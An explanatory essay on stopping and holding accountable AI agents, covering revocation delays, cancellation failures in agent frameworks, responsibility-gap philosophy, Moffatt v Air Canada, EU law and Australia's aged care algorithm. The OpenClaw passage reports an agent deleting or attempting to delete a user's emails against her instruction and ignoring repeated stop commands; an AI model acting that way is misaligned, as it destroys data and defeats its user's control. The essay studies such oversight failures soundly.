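The researchers tested this on 16 rented servers with Keycloak, a widely used open-source login system. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four enforcement points, which guarded a set of files and a database. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its four enforcement points and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation but couldn't pass it on, so its enforcement points allowed all 112 of the calls sent to them, out of 225 in the whole test. Once the researchers restored the connection and the revocation reached the enforcement points, the system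 refused every call.

The researchers decided beforehand how many calls would go to the disconnected side, so the 112 is not a failure rate. The test shows that a revocation can look successful to the issuer while having no effect in half the system. An observer who sees only the first four stages cannot tell this case from a successful revocation, because the records are identical. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every listed enforcement point has confirmed it and no forbidden action has followed. Even then, an unlisted enforcement point could still accept the token.

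Cancelling a task is even less certain to work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software frameworks that developers use to build AI agents. In at least one configuration of each, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The result could depend on details that a manager would never see. Three of the frameworks cleanly stopped a tool that was written to allow interruption, but when the same tool ran on a separate thread, it ran to completion.

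Timeouts and pauses had similar gaps. With three of the frameworks (Microsoft's Agent Framework and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph), a program could report a timeout and the action would still happen afterwards. OpenAI's kit did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, so a developer would learn of the problem in advance. Five of the six frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, another action that had started in parallel went ahead during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it.

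Khan tested tiny programs without an AI model, so his results show that these failures exist but give little evidence of how often customers encounter them. His remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures he had measured, but it cannot block an action that reaches the outside world by another path.

### Removing one link

Sometimes the shop wants to end one delegation and keep the rest. Suppose the refund agent and a warranty agent have each authorised the same sub-agent to check photos. If the shop withdraws only the refund agent's delegation, the sub-agent should keep working for the warranty agent.

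Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let *G* be the network of all delegations and reach(*G*) the set of AI agents that at least one unbroken chain connects to a principal. Removing the link *e* should affect

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

which means the agents whose every chain ran through that link. The photo checker has another chain, so it is not in this set.

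Simpler methods revoke authority from too many agents or too few. Cutting off everything below the link would disable the photo checker and anyone it had delegated to. In artificial networks of 100 to 2,000 agents, this method wrongly cut off between 6 and 80 agents on average. A company that revokes authority only within its own systems would miss a sub-agent at another company whose authority came entirely through the removed link.

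When a shop removes two links together, its software must calculate their combined effect. If the shop withdraws both the refund agent's and the warranty agent's delegations, the photo checker should lose its authority. But software that calculates the effect of each removal separately would find the chain through the other agent intact each time and leave the photo checker running.

The formula assumes that any one chain is enough. If the photo checker needed permission from both agents, losing either permission should stop it. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the revocation, so the problem in the Keycloak test could still occur even if the list of who should stop is correct.

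### Blocking at the last possible moment

The surest place to refuse an action is the last point where anything can still prevent it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls this point the effect frontier. For a refund, it might be the moment the bank commits to the transfer.

If a system checks permission even slightly before it acts, it can miss a revocation made in between. Santos-Grueiro tested this in Kafka, a system that companies use to pass streams of data between programs. He let a write request pass its permission check, paused it there, and then removed the permission. After every server in the test had confirmed the removal, he let the request continue, and Kafka still wrote the data.

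His solution is a fence, which blocks any new use of the old permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. The paused request may still go through, but only before that report. In a test with a fixed set of servers, the fence closed the gap for one kind of write without blocking unrelated requests. Other kinds of write would need their own analysis.

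Similarly, an empty queue does not mean that all work has finished. NATS, another messaging system, can report no stored or waiting messages while a program can still act on one it has already received. The shop's queue could likewise show zero refunds at 12:05 while a worker program is about to pay the last one.

### Root-scoped quiescence

A fence covers one service, and the shop also needs to know when its old grant has stopped working everywhere. In a September 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang propose a certificate for this state, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The "root" is the principal at the start of an authority chain, and "quiescence" means that the principal's old grant can no longer cause any new protected action. Other principals' work may continue.

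The argument starts from a worker program that serves two principals. Suppose it runs remotely and pays refunds for both the shop and a furniture store. The shop's refund agent has put a refund in the worker's queue and reserved the money with a payment company. The manager then shuts everything down. The task service confirms the cancellation, the issuer cancels the token, and the refund agent's program exits.

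All three signs suggest success, but the queue still holds the refund, so the worker can turn the reservation into a payment. Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment, but it would also stop the furniture store's refunds, which the shop has no right to do. If the worker keeps running, the shop's refund might go through under the furniture store's authority. The shop has to stop its own leftover work without affecting other work.

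Zhu and Wang's procedure has five parts:

1. **The cut.** A central ledger records that the shop's current grant has ended. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or widen authority under it. The same entry fixes a list of every service where the old grant could have an effect, and of every message between services that already carries its authority. The cut does not stop work that had its authority beforehand.
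2. **The fences.** Each service on the list learns of the cut and installs a fence at the point where it commits to an action. After that, it refuses all requests under the old grant.
3. **Receipts.** The service issues an exact receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before its fence went up, including those it accepted after the cut.
4. **Messages in transit.** Every message on the list must end in exactly one way: a listed service accepts it as a job, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
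5. **Handover.** If a job also has sufficient authority from the furniture store, the system can switch the job to that authority. It has to check the store's current grant and make the switch in a single step, and the job must stay exactly the same. A job that needs both principals' consent cannot continue.

Suppose authority is withdrawn at noon and the payment company's fence takes effect at 12:02. The company issues a receipt for a refund it accepts at 12:01 and refuses one that arrives at 12:03. Each service applies its fence according to the order of events in its own log, so the companies' clocks don't have to agree.

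The fence's position determines how many of the 20 queued refunds it can stop. If the payment company commits to each refund only when it leaves the queue, and four have left by 12:02, the fence blocks the other 16 and saves £2,400. If the company committed to all 20 when they entered the queue, the fence saves nothing.

Messages need separate accounting because every service can truthfully report that it has nothing left to do while a refund is still on its way. The sender checks its outbox just after the message leaves, and the receiver checks its inbox just before the message arrives. To rule this out, the procedure requires three lists to match:

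messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages with a final outcome

The comparison uses each message's unique identifier. A simple count could miss a problem, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

A separate program then examines the evidence and gives one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has its fence, and the evidence accounts for every job, earlier action and message | The shop can rely on the old grant causing no new payments |
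| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something is still open | One refund is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nothing is known to be open | The worker's operator does not answer |

If one refund is known to be open and another service has not responded, the verdict is still "not quiescent", because missing evidence does not change the verdict on a known problem. A service that has not responded stays indeterminate, even after a week. If a company offers no way to inspect its queue, install a fence or rely on an expiry date, an outsider cannot distinguish a finished job from a delayed one, so a shop with that supplier would get "indeterminate" every time.

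Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 cases, and all ended as they had specified. In the most informative ones, a program scheduled an action, confirmed that it had received a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway. The action succeeded in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the fence refused it. Two further cases also ended in refusal: a restart after the fence went up, and a process that had started before the cut.

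A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had corrupted, even though they had recalculated the checksums to make the files look intact.

None of these tests involved a real provider. The actions were entries in a local file, and the service names were only labels. The results therefore support the program's logic but don't show whether banks or cloud companies would install such fences. Zhu and Wang also prove that a certificate is never wrong if the list of services is complete and each fence works. A forgotten nightly retry job would make the list incomplete.

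### An AI agent that did not stop on command

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, ran into a more basic problem with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, in her case a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reported the incident for Fortune in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue explained in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, that she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

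Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, shortening earlier material to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait. Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear old emails while she told it to stop three times in about two minutes, first with "Do not do that" and finally with "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

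Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

OpenClaw apparently had a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" aborts a task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. Her longer messages probably reached the AI model as ordinary conversation. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop a run, but the phrase still has to be the whole message (OpenClaw, 2026). People in a hurry are unlikely to remember such rules, so a button that works outside the model would be safer.

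Killing the processes helped because that computer was sending the commands one at a time. It would have come too late if the agent had sent the mail provider a single request to delete everything. A login that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox even after the model lost the instruction.

### Stopping without making things worse

An abrupt stop can also do harm. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £150, then marks the order as refunded, then emails her. If someone kills the program after the payment but before the order is marked, the employee who takes over may refund her again.

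A paused system can repeat an action when it resumes. In Khan's tests, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph did this because they reran the interrupted step from the beginning. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat the action.

The right way to stop the refund agent depends on why the shop is stopping it. If a fraudster has taken control of the agent, the shop should block all 20 queued refunds and identify the genuine ones later. If the manager revoked the grant because the shop is changing its software, the customers are probably owed their money, and blocking the refunds would only delay it. Bucci and Lu recommend deciding in advance whether actions under way may finish and how to record them. The shop could have two stop procedures, one that blocks everything at once and one that accepts no new refunds but completes those in progress.

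Either way, the shop could leave the refund agent permission to record what it has done, but not to pay. Zhu and Wang's certificate does not reverse earlier payments, and they treat any later correction as a new process that needs its own authority. The refund agent's authority has just ended, so someone else must be able to reclaim a wrong refund.

Someone reachable must also have the power to stop the agent. The shop's grant gives that power only to the customer service manager. If an employee notices a problem at noon and the manager does not answer until 1:30, the agent can pay out another £1,500 before anyone revokes the grant. Together with the £3,250 described earlier, up to £4,750 could be paid out after noon, unless the agent reaches its daily limit first.

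The shop could let several employees stop the refund agent and allow only the manager to restart it. That makes a mistaken stop more likely, but a late refund usually does less harm than a wrong one. For a system that dispatches ambulances, a delay could do more harm than a wrong dispatch, and staff would need a manual service ready before they switched it off.

A drill would show whether the arrangement works. An employee could phone the manager without warning, have a test grant revoked, and then send a £1 test refund along every known route once a minute until each route refuses it. The time the slowest route takes to refuse is the delay to use in the shop's own calculation. Any test refund already in the queue when the grant is revoked shows whether the system still completes work it accepted earlier.

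## Who answers for each stage

If £3,250 leaves the shop's account after the manager has revoked the refund agent's grant, those involved can each blame someone else. The manager revoked the grant on time, the engineers built the queue as the shop had asked, and the payment company accepted the token for its usual 15 minutes. The shop can settle such disputes more easily if it considers each stage separately, because someone who could have prevented a failure at one stage may have had no part in another.

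| Stage | What can go wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who can demand an explanation | Which record would show what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | The manager allows refunds of up to £200, but the shop's rules let the manager approve only £150 | The manager; whoever issued the credential | The shop's directors | The grant, and the shop's rules on the day the manager signed it |
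| Exercised | The refund agent turns down a customer whose kettle arrived broken | Whoever wrote the agent's instruction and tested it; staff, if the case reached them | The customer; a court; the Competition and Markets Authority | The customer's messages and photo, the rule the agent applied, and the result |
| Constrained | The payment service pays £260 because nobody entered the £200 limit | The administrator of the payment service; the manager, by asking for a test | The directors; the shop's auditors | The history of the service's settings, and its log of checks |
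| Revoked | Queued refunds go out after the grant has ended | The manager; the engineers who built the queue; the payment company | The directors; the shop, from the payment company | The time of the revocation, and the time each service began to refuse |

The payments look normal, so the directors could spot a faulty assignment only by comparing the grant with the rule that capped the manager's power. A court can demand an explanation from a public body.

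When the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, an employee could have prevented the mistake only if the case had reached them. Otherwise, the people to ask are those who wrote the instruction, chose the AI model and tested it. They need the photo and the returns policy as they stood that day, because they could learn little from a log entry that reads "refused".

In the case of the £260 payment, the agent requested the wrong amount and no limit was in place to stop it. If the shop corrects only the agent, the payment service will still pay the next wrong amount. The current settings may show a limit that someone added after the mistake, so the shop also needs the history of the settings.

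When a revocation is late, the recorded times show how much loss each delay caused. The manager answers for deciding late, the engineers for the queue, and the payment company for its 15-minute delay. But the shop can get the payment company's records only if their contract allows it or a court orders it, so the shop should arrange access before it needs them.

The customer can question only the decision that affected her, although its cause may lie in an earlier stage. She may therefore depend on the directors or a regulator to investigate that stage.

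### The responsibility gap

The table assumes that somebody could have prevented each failure. The philosopher Andreas Matthias disputed this for machines that learn, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, meaning that they can predict its behaviour and influence it.
2. A machine that learns while in use comes to follow rules that its makers did not write and that its users cannot foresee.
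3. So neither the makers nor the users control some of what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for those actions.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The second premise fits many current AI agents less well than the machines he had in mind. A refund agent's AI model usually stays the same between updates, so the shop can test the same model it will use. The agent is still partly unpredictable, though, because tests cover only a sample of cases and nobody wrote the rule that led it to refuse a particular customer.

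Most replies reject the first premise, at least if it requires control over every action. One is that people can be responsible for choosing to deploy the system. Someone at the shop gave the refund agent access to money, knowing they could not predict every payment. A person who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but still answers for letting it loose. This reply works for the kinds of harm the shop knew or should have known about, but is less convincing for a harm nobody could have imagined.

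Another reply relies on the duty to supervise. Even if nobody could have predicted the first wrong refund, somebody may have been able to notice the problem before the tenth. That person is then at fault for not looking, provided that looking would have revealed it.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Statutes that treat a program's decision as "taken to be made" by an official do something similar, though they do not require the official to accept blame. An advance agreement ensures that somebody has to answer, but a person's willingness to accept blame does not settle whether they deserve it for something they could not control.

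Matthias's argument is strongest about blame. A court can order a company to pay for an employee's negligence without finding that the directors did anything wrong, and a shop can investigate and explain a failure it did not foresee. Even if nobody deserves blame for a particular refusal, the customer can get her money and an explanation.

### Blaming the nearest human

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

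One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. They made the error, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

The shop's finance approver could end up in the same position if she approves a fraudulent claim because she is too rushed to check it. Her name is on the approval, so an investigation that stops at the last human decision will stop with her, even though someone else chose how many requests she gets and what her screen shows.

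Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a test for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under their tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating a system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The approver may well know that people will blame her, but she cannot know what the refund agent left out. The manager might satisfy both parts of the condition after proper testing. If nobody does, the shop has a reason not to use the agent yet. Under this condition, the responsibility gap is a design fault that people can correct. The condition is less useful for dividing responsibility afterwards, because an engineer at the software supplier could satisfy it alone, even if nobody at the shop understood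 the system.

### What a responsible official needs

Many rules for automated decisions require an organisation to name a responsible person. This helps a court or parliamentary committee know whom to question. But by Bovens's definition, accountability also requires a forum that asks questions and can impose consequences, and a person who can give a real answer.

To answer for a stage, an official has to know which decisions the system makes, what errors it made in tests and what has changed since. If the supplier keeps this information secret, the official can only repeat what the supplier says.

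Checking decisions also takes time. Only the chief executive of Australia's disability insurance agency may replace wrong automated decisions. If each check took a minute, the chief executive could check about one in 1,400 of a day's claims in eight hours. Checking a random sample and looking for patterns in complaints would be a better use of the time, but staff would have to do most of that work.

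The official also needs the power to change the system, including to stop it, alter its rules and pay for repairs. Someone who can only correct individual cases will keep correcting the same mistake. An official without these powers is a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

Naming a responsible manager could still help before anything goes wrong. A manager who expects to face questions has a reason to insist on tests before signing. If the shop will not provide them, the manager can refuse the role, as long as the shop lets people refuse.

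*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and to whom they can escalate a problem, since an organisation chart shows none of this. It also recommends recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

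### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company that tried to avoid answering for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

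Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another, so Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the other page.

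The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, did not take reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action the software took. It is still a useful answer to the responsibility gap, because Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, without relying on apparent authority. He did not need to know whether anyone could have predicted the reply, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

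### Deployers and manufacturers in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, and places most of a deployer's duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but probably not one that pays a shop's refunds. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the text with a summary, an employer that uses such a system to sort job applications has to:

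- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- suspend the system, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

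None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one of the standards by October 2026.

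| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including for AI that deals directly with people |
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold or put into service after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
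| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A high-risk system that a provider put on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. A private employer could therefore install a hiring system in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design.

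The same regulation weakened the staff training duty, which already applies. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Two rights for people affected by AI systems kept their original start date of 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that the transparency rules took effect then, so people should generally learn when they are dealing with an AI system. People also have a right to have the deployer explain a decision based on a high-risk system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* dates to the same day. It is unclear how useful that right is for now, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

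The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation, mainly from manufacturers. It extends the definition of a product to software, according to a European Parliament summary. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

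Under the directive, a court assessing whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on Matthias's second premise alone as a defence.

However, most wrong decisions about money fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. If faulty software makes an oven overheat and burn a kitchen, the owner can claim from the manufacturer. A customer who wrongly loses a £180 refund, or an applicant who wrongly loses a job, has to rely on other law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, so such claims still depend largely on each country's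 rules.

### Whether good results are enough

The owner of a system may have had no right to make its decisions, even if they compensate everyone it harms. Stone and Mittelstadt treat this as a question of legitimacy, which they place before fairness. Legitimacy concerns whether someone should have a power, while fairness concerns how they use it. They warn against using public approval as the test of legitimacy, since Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. A company that uses software to exercise a power it already holds legitimately may need no new justification, but a supplier that gains influence over decisions the state used to make does need one.

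*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) argues that people hold power rightly only if the community in which they exercise it can find out that they do. Lazar grounds authority in authorisation, which he compares with consent. Consent means little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and it must be public enough for others to rely on it and for the giver to withdraw it. None of this is possible if those in power act in secret. Those who use a decision system must therefore be able to explain how it decides and show who authorised each decision-maker, all the way back to the public.

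Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. In Lazar's view, having authority is hard to separate from having evidence of it, because having authority over people consists partly in their being able to recognise it.

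Under this requirement, an explanation must be available on demand and clear enough for a reasonably competent person to follow, but nobody has to explain every decision to every citizen. If publishing the explanation would let people cheat the system or help a military enemy, it can go to elected representatives instead. Lazar also expects less of ordinary companies than of governments or of platforms that enforce laws for them. A shop that pays refunds would have to show that it has the right to run its business, but it may not owe customers the full procedure that a benefits agency owes claimants.

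One objection is that good outcomes may be enough, even without an explanation. Most patients would choose an unexplained treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. A benefit claimant might similarly prefer an opaque computer program that makes few errors to an official who makes many but can explain them.

Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Doctors can test a treatment in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust their doctors because both want the patient to recover. Decision systems often lack these advantages. A bank that rejects an applicant, for instance, never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. He adds that people have reason to object to being ruled by a dictator, even a wise and kind one.

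The point about the dictator will persuade only those who already think that equality matters apart from results. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson hold that the right to rule depends on how well the rulers govern, and Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important goal can override the need for authorisation. His point about testing is harder to dismiss, because even someone who cares only about outcomes needs a way to check that they are good and cannot simply take the operator's word for it. That is a reason to publish error rates and let outsiders test the system. Lazar still needs his argument about equality to show that anyone is owed the reasons behind a decision.

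### Who holds the records

Outsiders need records to check either the results of a decision or the right to make it, and the organisation under scrutiny usually keeps those records. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Without it, the only evidence of the exact words might have been on the airline's computers.

The tribunal also counted missing evidence against the airline. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It did not show what the bereavement fare would have been either. Rivers assumed that it would have produced any evidence of a different price, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. This kind of assumption, which lawyers call an adverse inference, penalises a party for not producing evidence, but a customer with no evidence at all may never get far enough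 in a claim to benefit from it.

Under the new product liability rules, a court similarly presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. The manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. It must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that had routinely deleted its logs before anyone complained might escape the presumption.

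Retention periods can therefore decide a case. The AI Act's six-month minimum covers only logs under the deployer's control, so an employer whose supplier stores everything may have no logs. Six months is also short compared with the time a dispute takes. The tribunal ruled 15 months after Moffatt used the chatbot, and in England a customer generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. Data protection law limits how long the shop may hold personal data, so it could keep the decision, the version of the rules and the evidence for as long as a claim is possible, and delete the rest of the conversation earlier.

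The shop could also email each customer the decision and the reason for it, and store a copy of its log with someone who cannot alter it. The shop's contract with the payment company should give the shop access to that company's records.

Whoever designs the log influences who gets blamed. An entry that reads "£260 approved by finance, 14:02" points to the approver. If the entry also showed that she had one minute to decide and that the screen left out the customer's photo, the directors would have reason to question whoever designed the screen and set her workload.

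## Australia's aged care assessments traced through all four stages

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much the Australian government will pay towards an older person's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and the algorithm converts them into one of eight funding levels. In *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based, so this is a decision system without an AI agent. An assessor who thinks a level is clinically wrong cannot replace it.

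### Where the level gets its legal force

The tool's authority comes from four grants:

| Grant | Who gave it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aged Care Act, section 78(1) | Parliament | Requires an official called the System Governor to set each person's level by following the rules |
| Aged Care Rules, section 62-5 | The aged care minister | Makes the IAT the tool that assessors must use |
| Aged Care Rules, section 81-10 | The aged care minister | Sets the criteria for each level |
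| Arrangement under section 582(1) of the Act | Senior officials, for the System Governor | Lets the algorithm make the decision |

The System Governor is the Secretary of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, according to the trade newsletter The Weekly Source (2026). The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) treats automated decisions as the System Governor's own, much as the disability insurance law treats them as its chief executive's. The Secretary therefore legally decides every case, but will have seen almost none of them. The minister, Sam Rae, signed the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) on 23 September, less than six weeks before the launch.

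Assessors get their authority separately. Most work for outside organisations, which have five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total. Staff called assessment delegates approve a person's access to care but do not choose the level of ongoing home support. The department lists that decision as automated in its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025).

An official had earlier given a different account, writing in an email on 14 October 2025 that "in practice" assessment delegates would make these decisions, using information from the tool. The email is in a file that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. A delegate who makes the decision might have some freedom in making it, but has nothing to decide if the algorithm makes it.

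### What officials knew before the launch

The department had collected a lot of data but had not tried out the final algorithm with binding results. In a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Their review did not cover whether such a system could replace a human decision-maker. They advised running the system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and noted that the department might still leave the final decision to a person.

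The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In a report on the tool published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, pointed out that the trials had tested earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. Officials told a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by the Nationals, an opposition party.

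Assessors had expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

The department knew before the launch that assessors would lose this power. In October 2025, officials discussed example scenarios for their guidance, and one warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". On the eve of the launch, the department prepared talking points for calls to tell assessment organisations that an assessor who planned to recommend ongoing home support would have to accept the algorithm's result. According to an online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, other emails show that the department warned Rae about this three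 days before the launch.

### From an interview to a funding level

An assessment for ongoing home support works like this:

1. The assessor goes through the tool's questions with the person. Where they apply, she also uses some of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of mobility or depression.
2. The algorithm works out what the person can and cannot do.
3. It considers how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
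4. It adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that set the person apart from others with similar abilities and help.
5. It assigns a level from 1 to 8, places the person in a more basic support programme, or finds them ineligible for ongoing home support.

A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. In November 2025 the annual amounts ranged from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* by the care platform Mable. Level 3 paid A$21,966 and level 4 paid A$29,696, so someone just below the level 4 threshold received A$7,730 a year less than someone just above it.

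The minister's rules set out the second and third steps but not the equations for the fourth, so a family could not calculate a level from the law alone. In October 2025 an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", meaning that its equations could be understood. A year later the Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it, meaning that the public did not know enough about the equations. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether it was enough for outside experts to reproduce a result.

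The person receives a written notice within 14 days of the decision. It gives the level and quarterly budget, summarises the person's needs and goals, and lists the approved services, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2025). It must also explain how to ask for a review. The Act requires a notice about a priority category to include reasons, but doesn't require this for a notice about a funding level. A person who asks for a review must give reasons for disagreeing.

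The petition describes one such decision. Its author's partner has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength, and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the old scheme, the partner was on level 3 of four, worth about A$40,000 a year. After a reassessment, the algorithm assigned level 3 of eight, which pays little more than half as much. The couple could not cover the difference from a pension of A$900 a fortnight, so the physiotherapy would have to stop.

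This account comes from the family and does not include the assessor's answers or the calculation. The assessor may have recorded something wrongly, the algorithm may have given the tumour too little weight, or the old level may have been generous. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the notice does not have to give the family enough information to tell which one is right.

### Why assessors cannot change the level

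When the tool was launched, its software still had an override function, which required assessors to enter a reason. The department allowed overrides for residential care and for certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not for moving someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. Assessors could still override a home support level in the software, but they no longer had the authority to do so. There was no exception for First Nations people, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations.

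The department said that section 81-10 of the rules prescribes the criteria for each level and allows no other result. If that is right, the main obstacle to an override is the law rather than the software. The Act requires the System Governor to follow the rules whether a person or a program makes the decision, so an official who applied the same criteria by hand would have to reach the same level. The Act also lets the System Governor replace an automated decision with a new one, but the new level would presumably have to follow the rules too.

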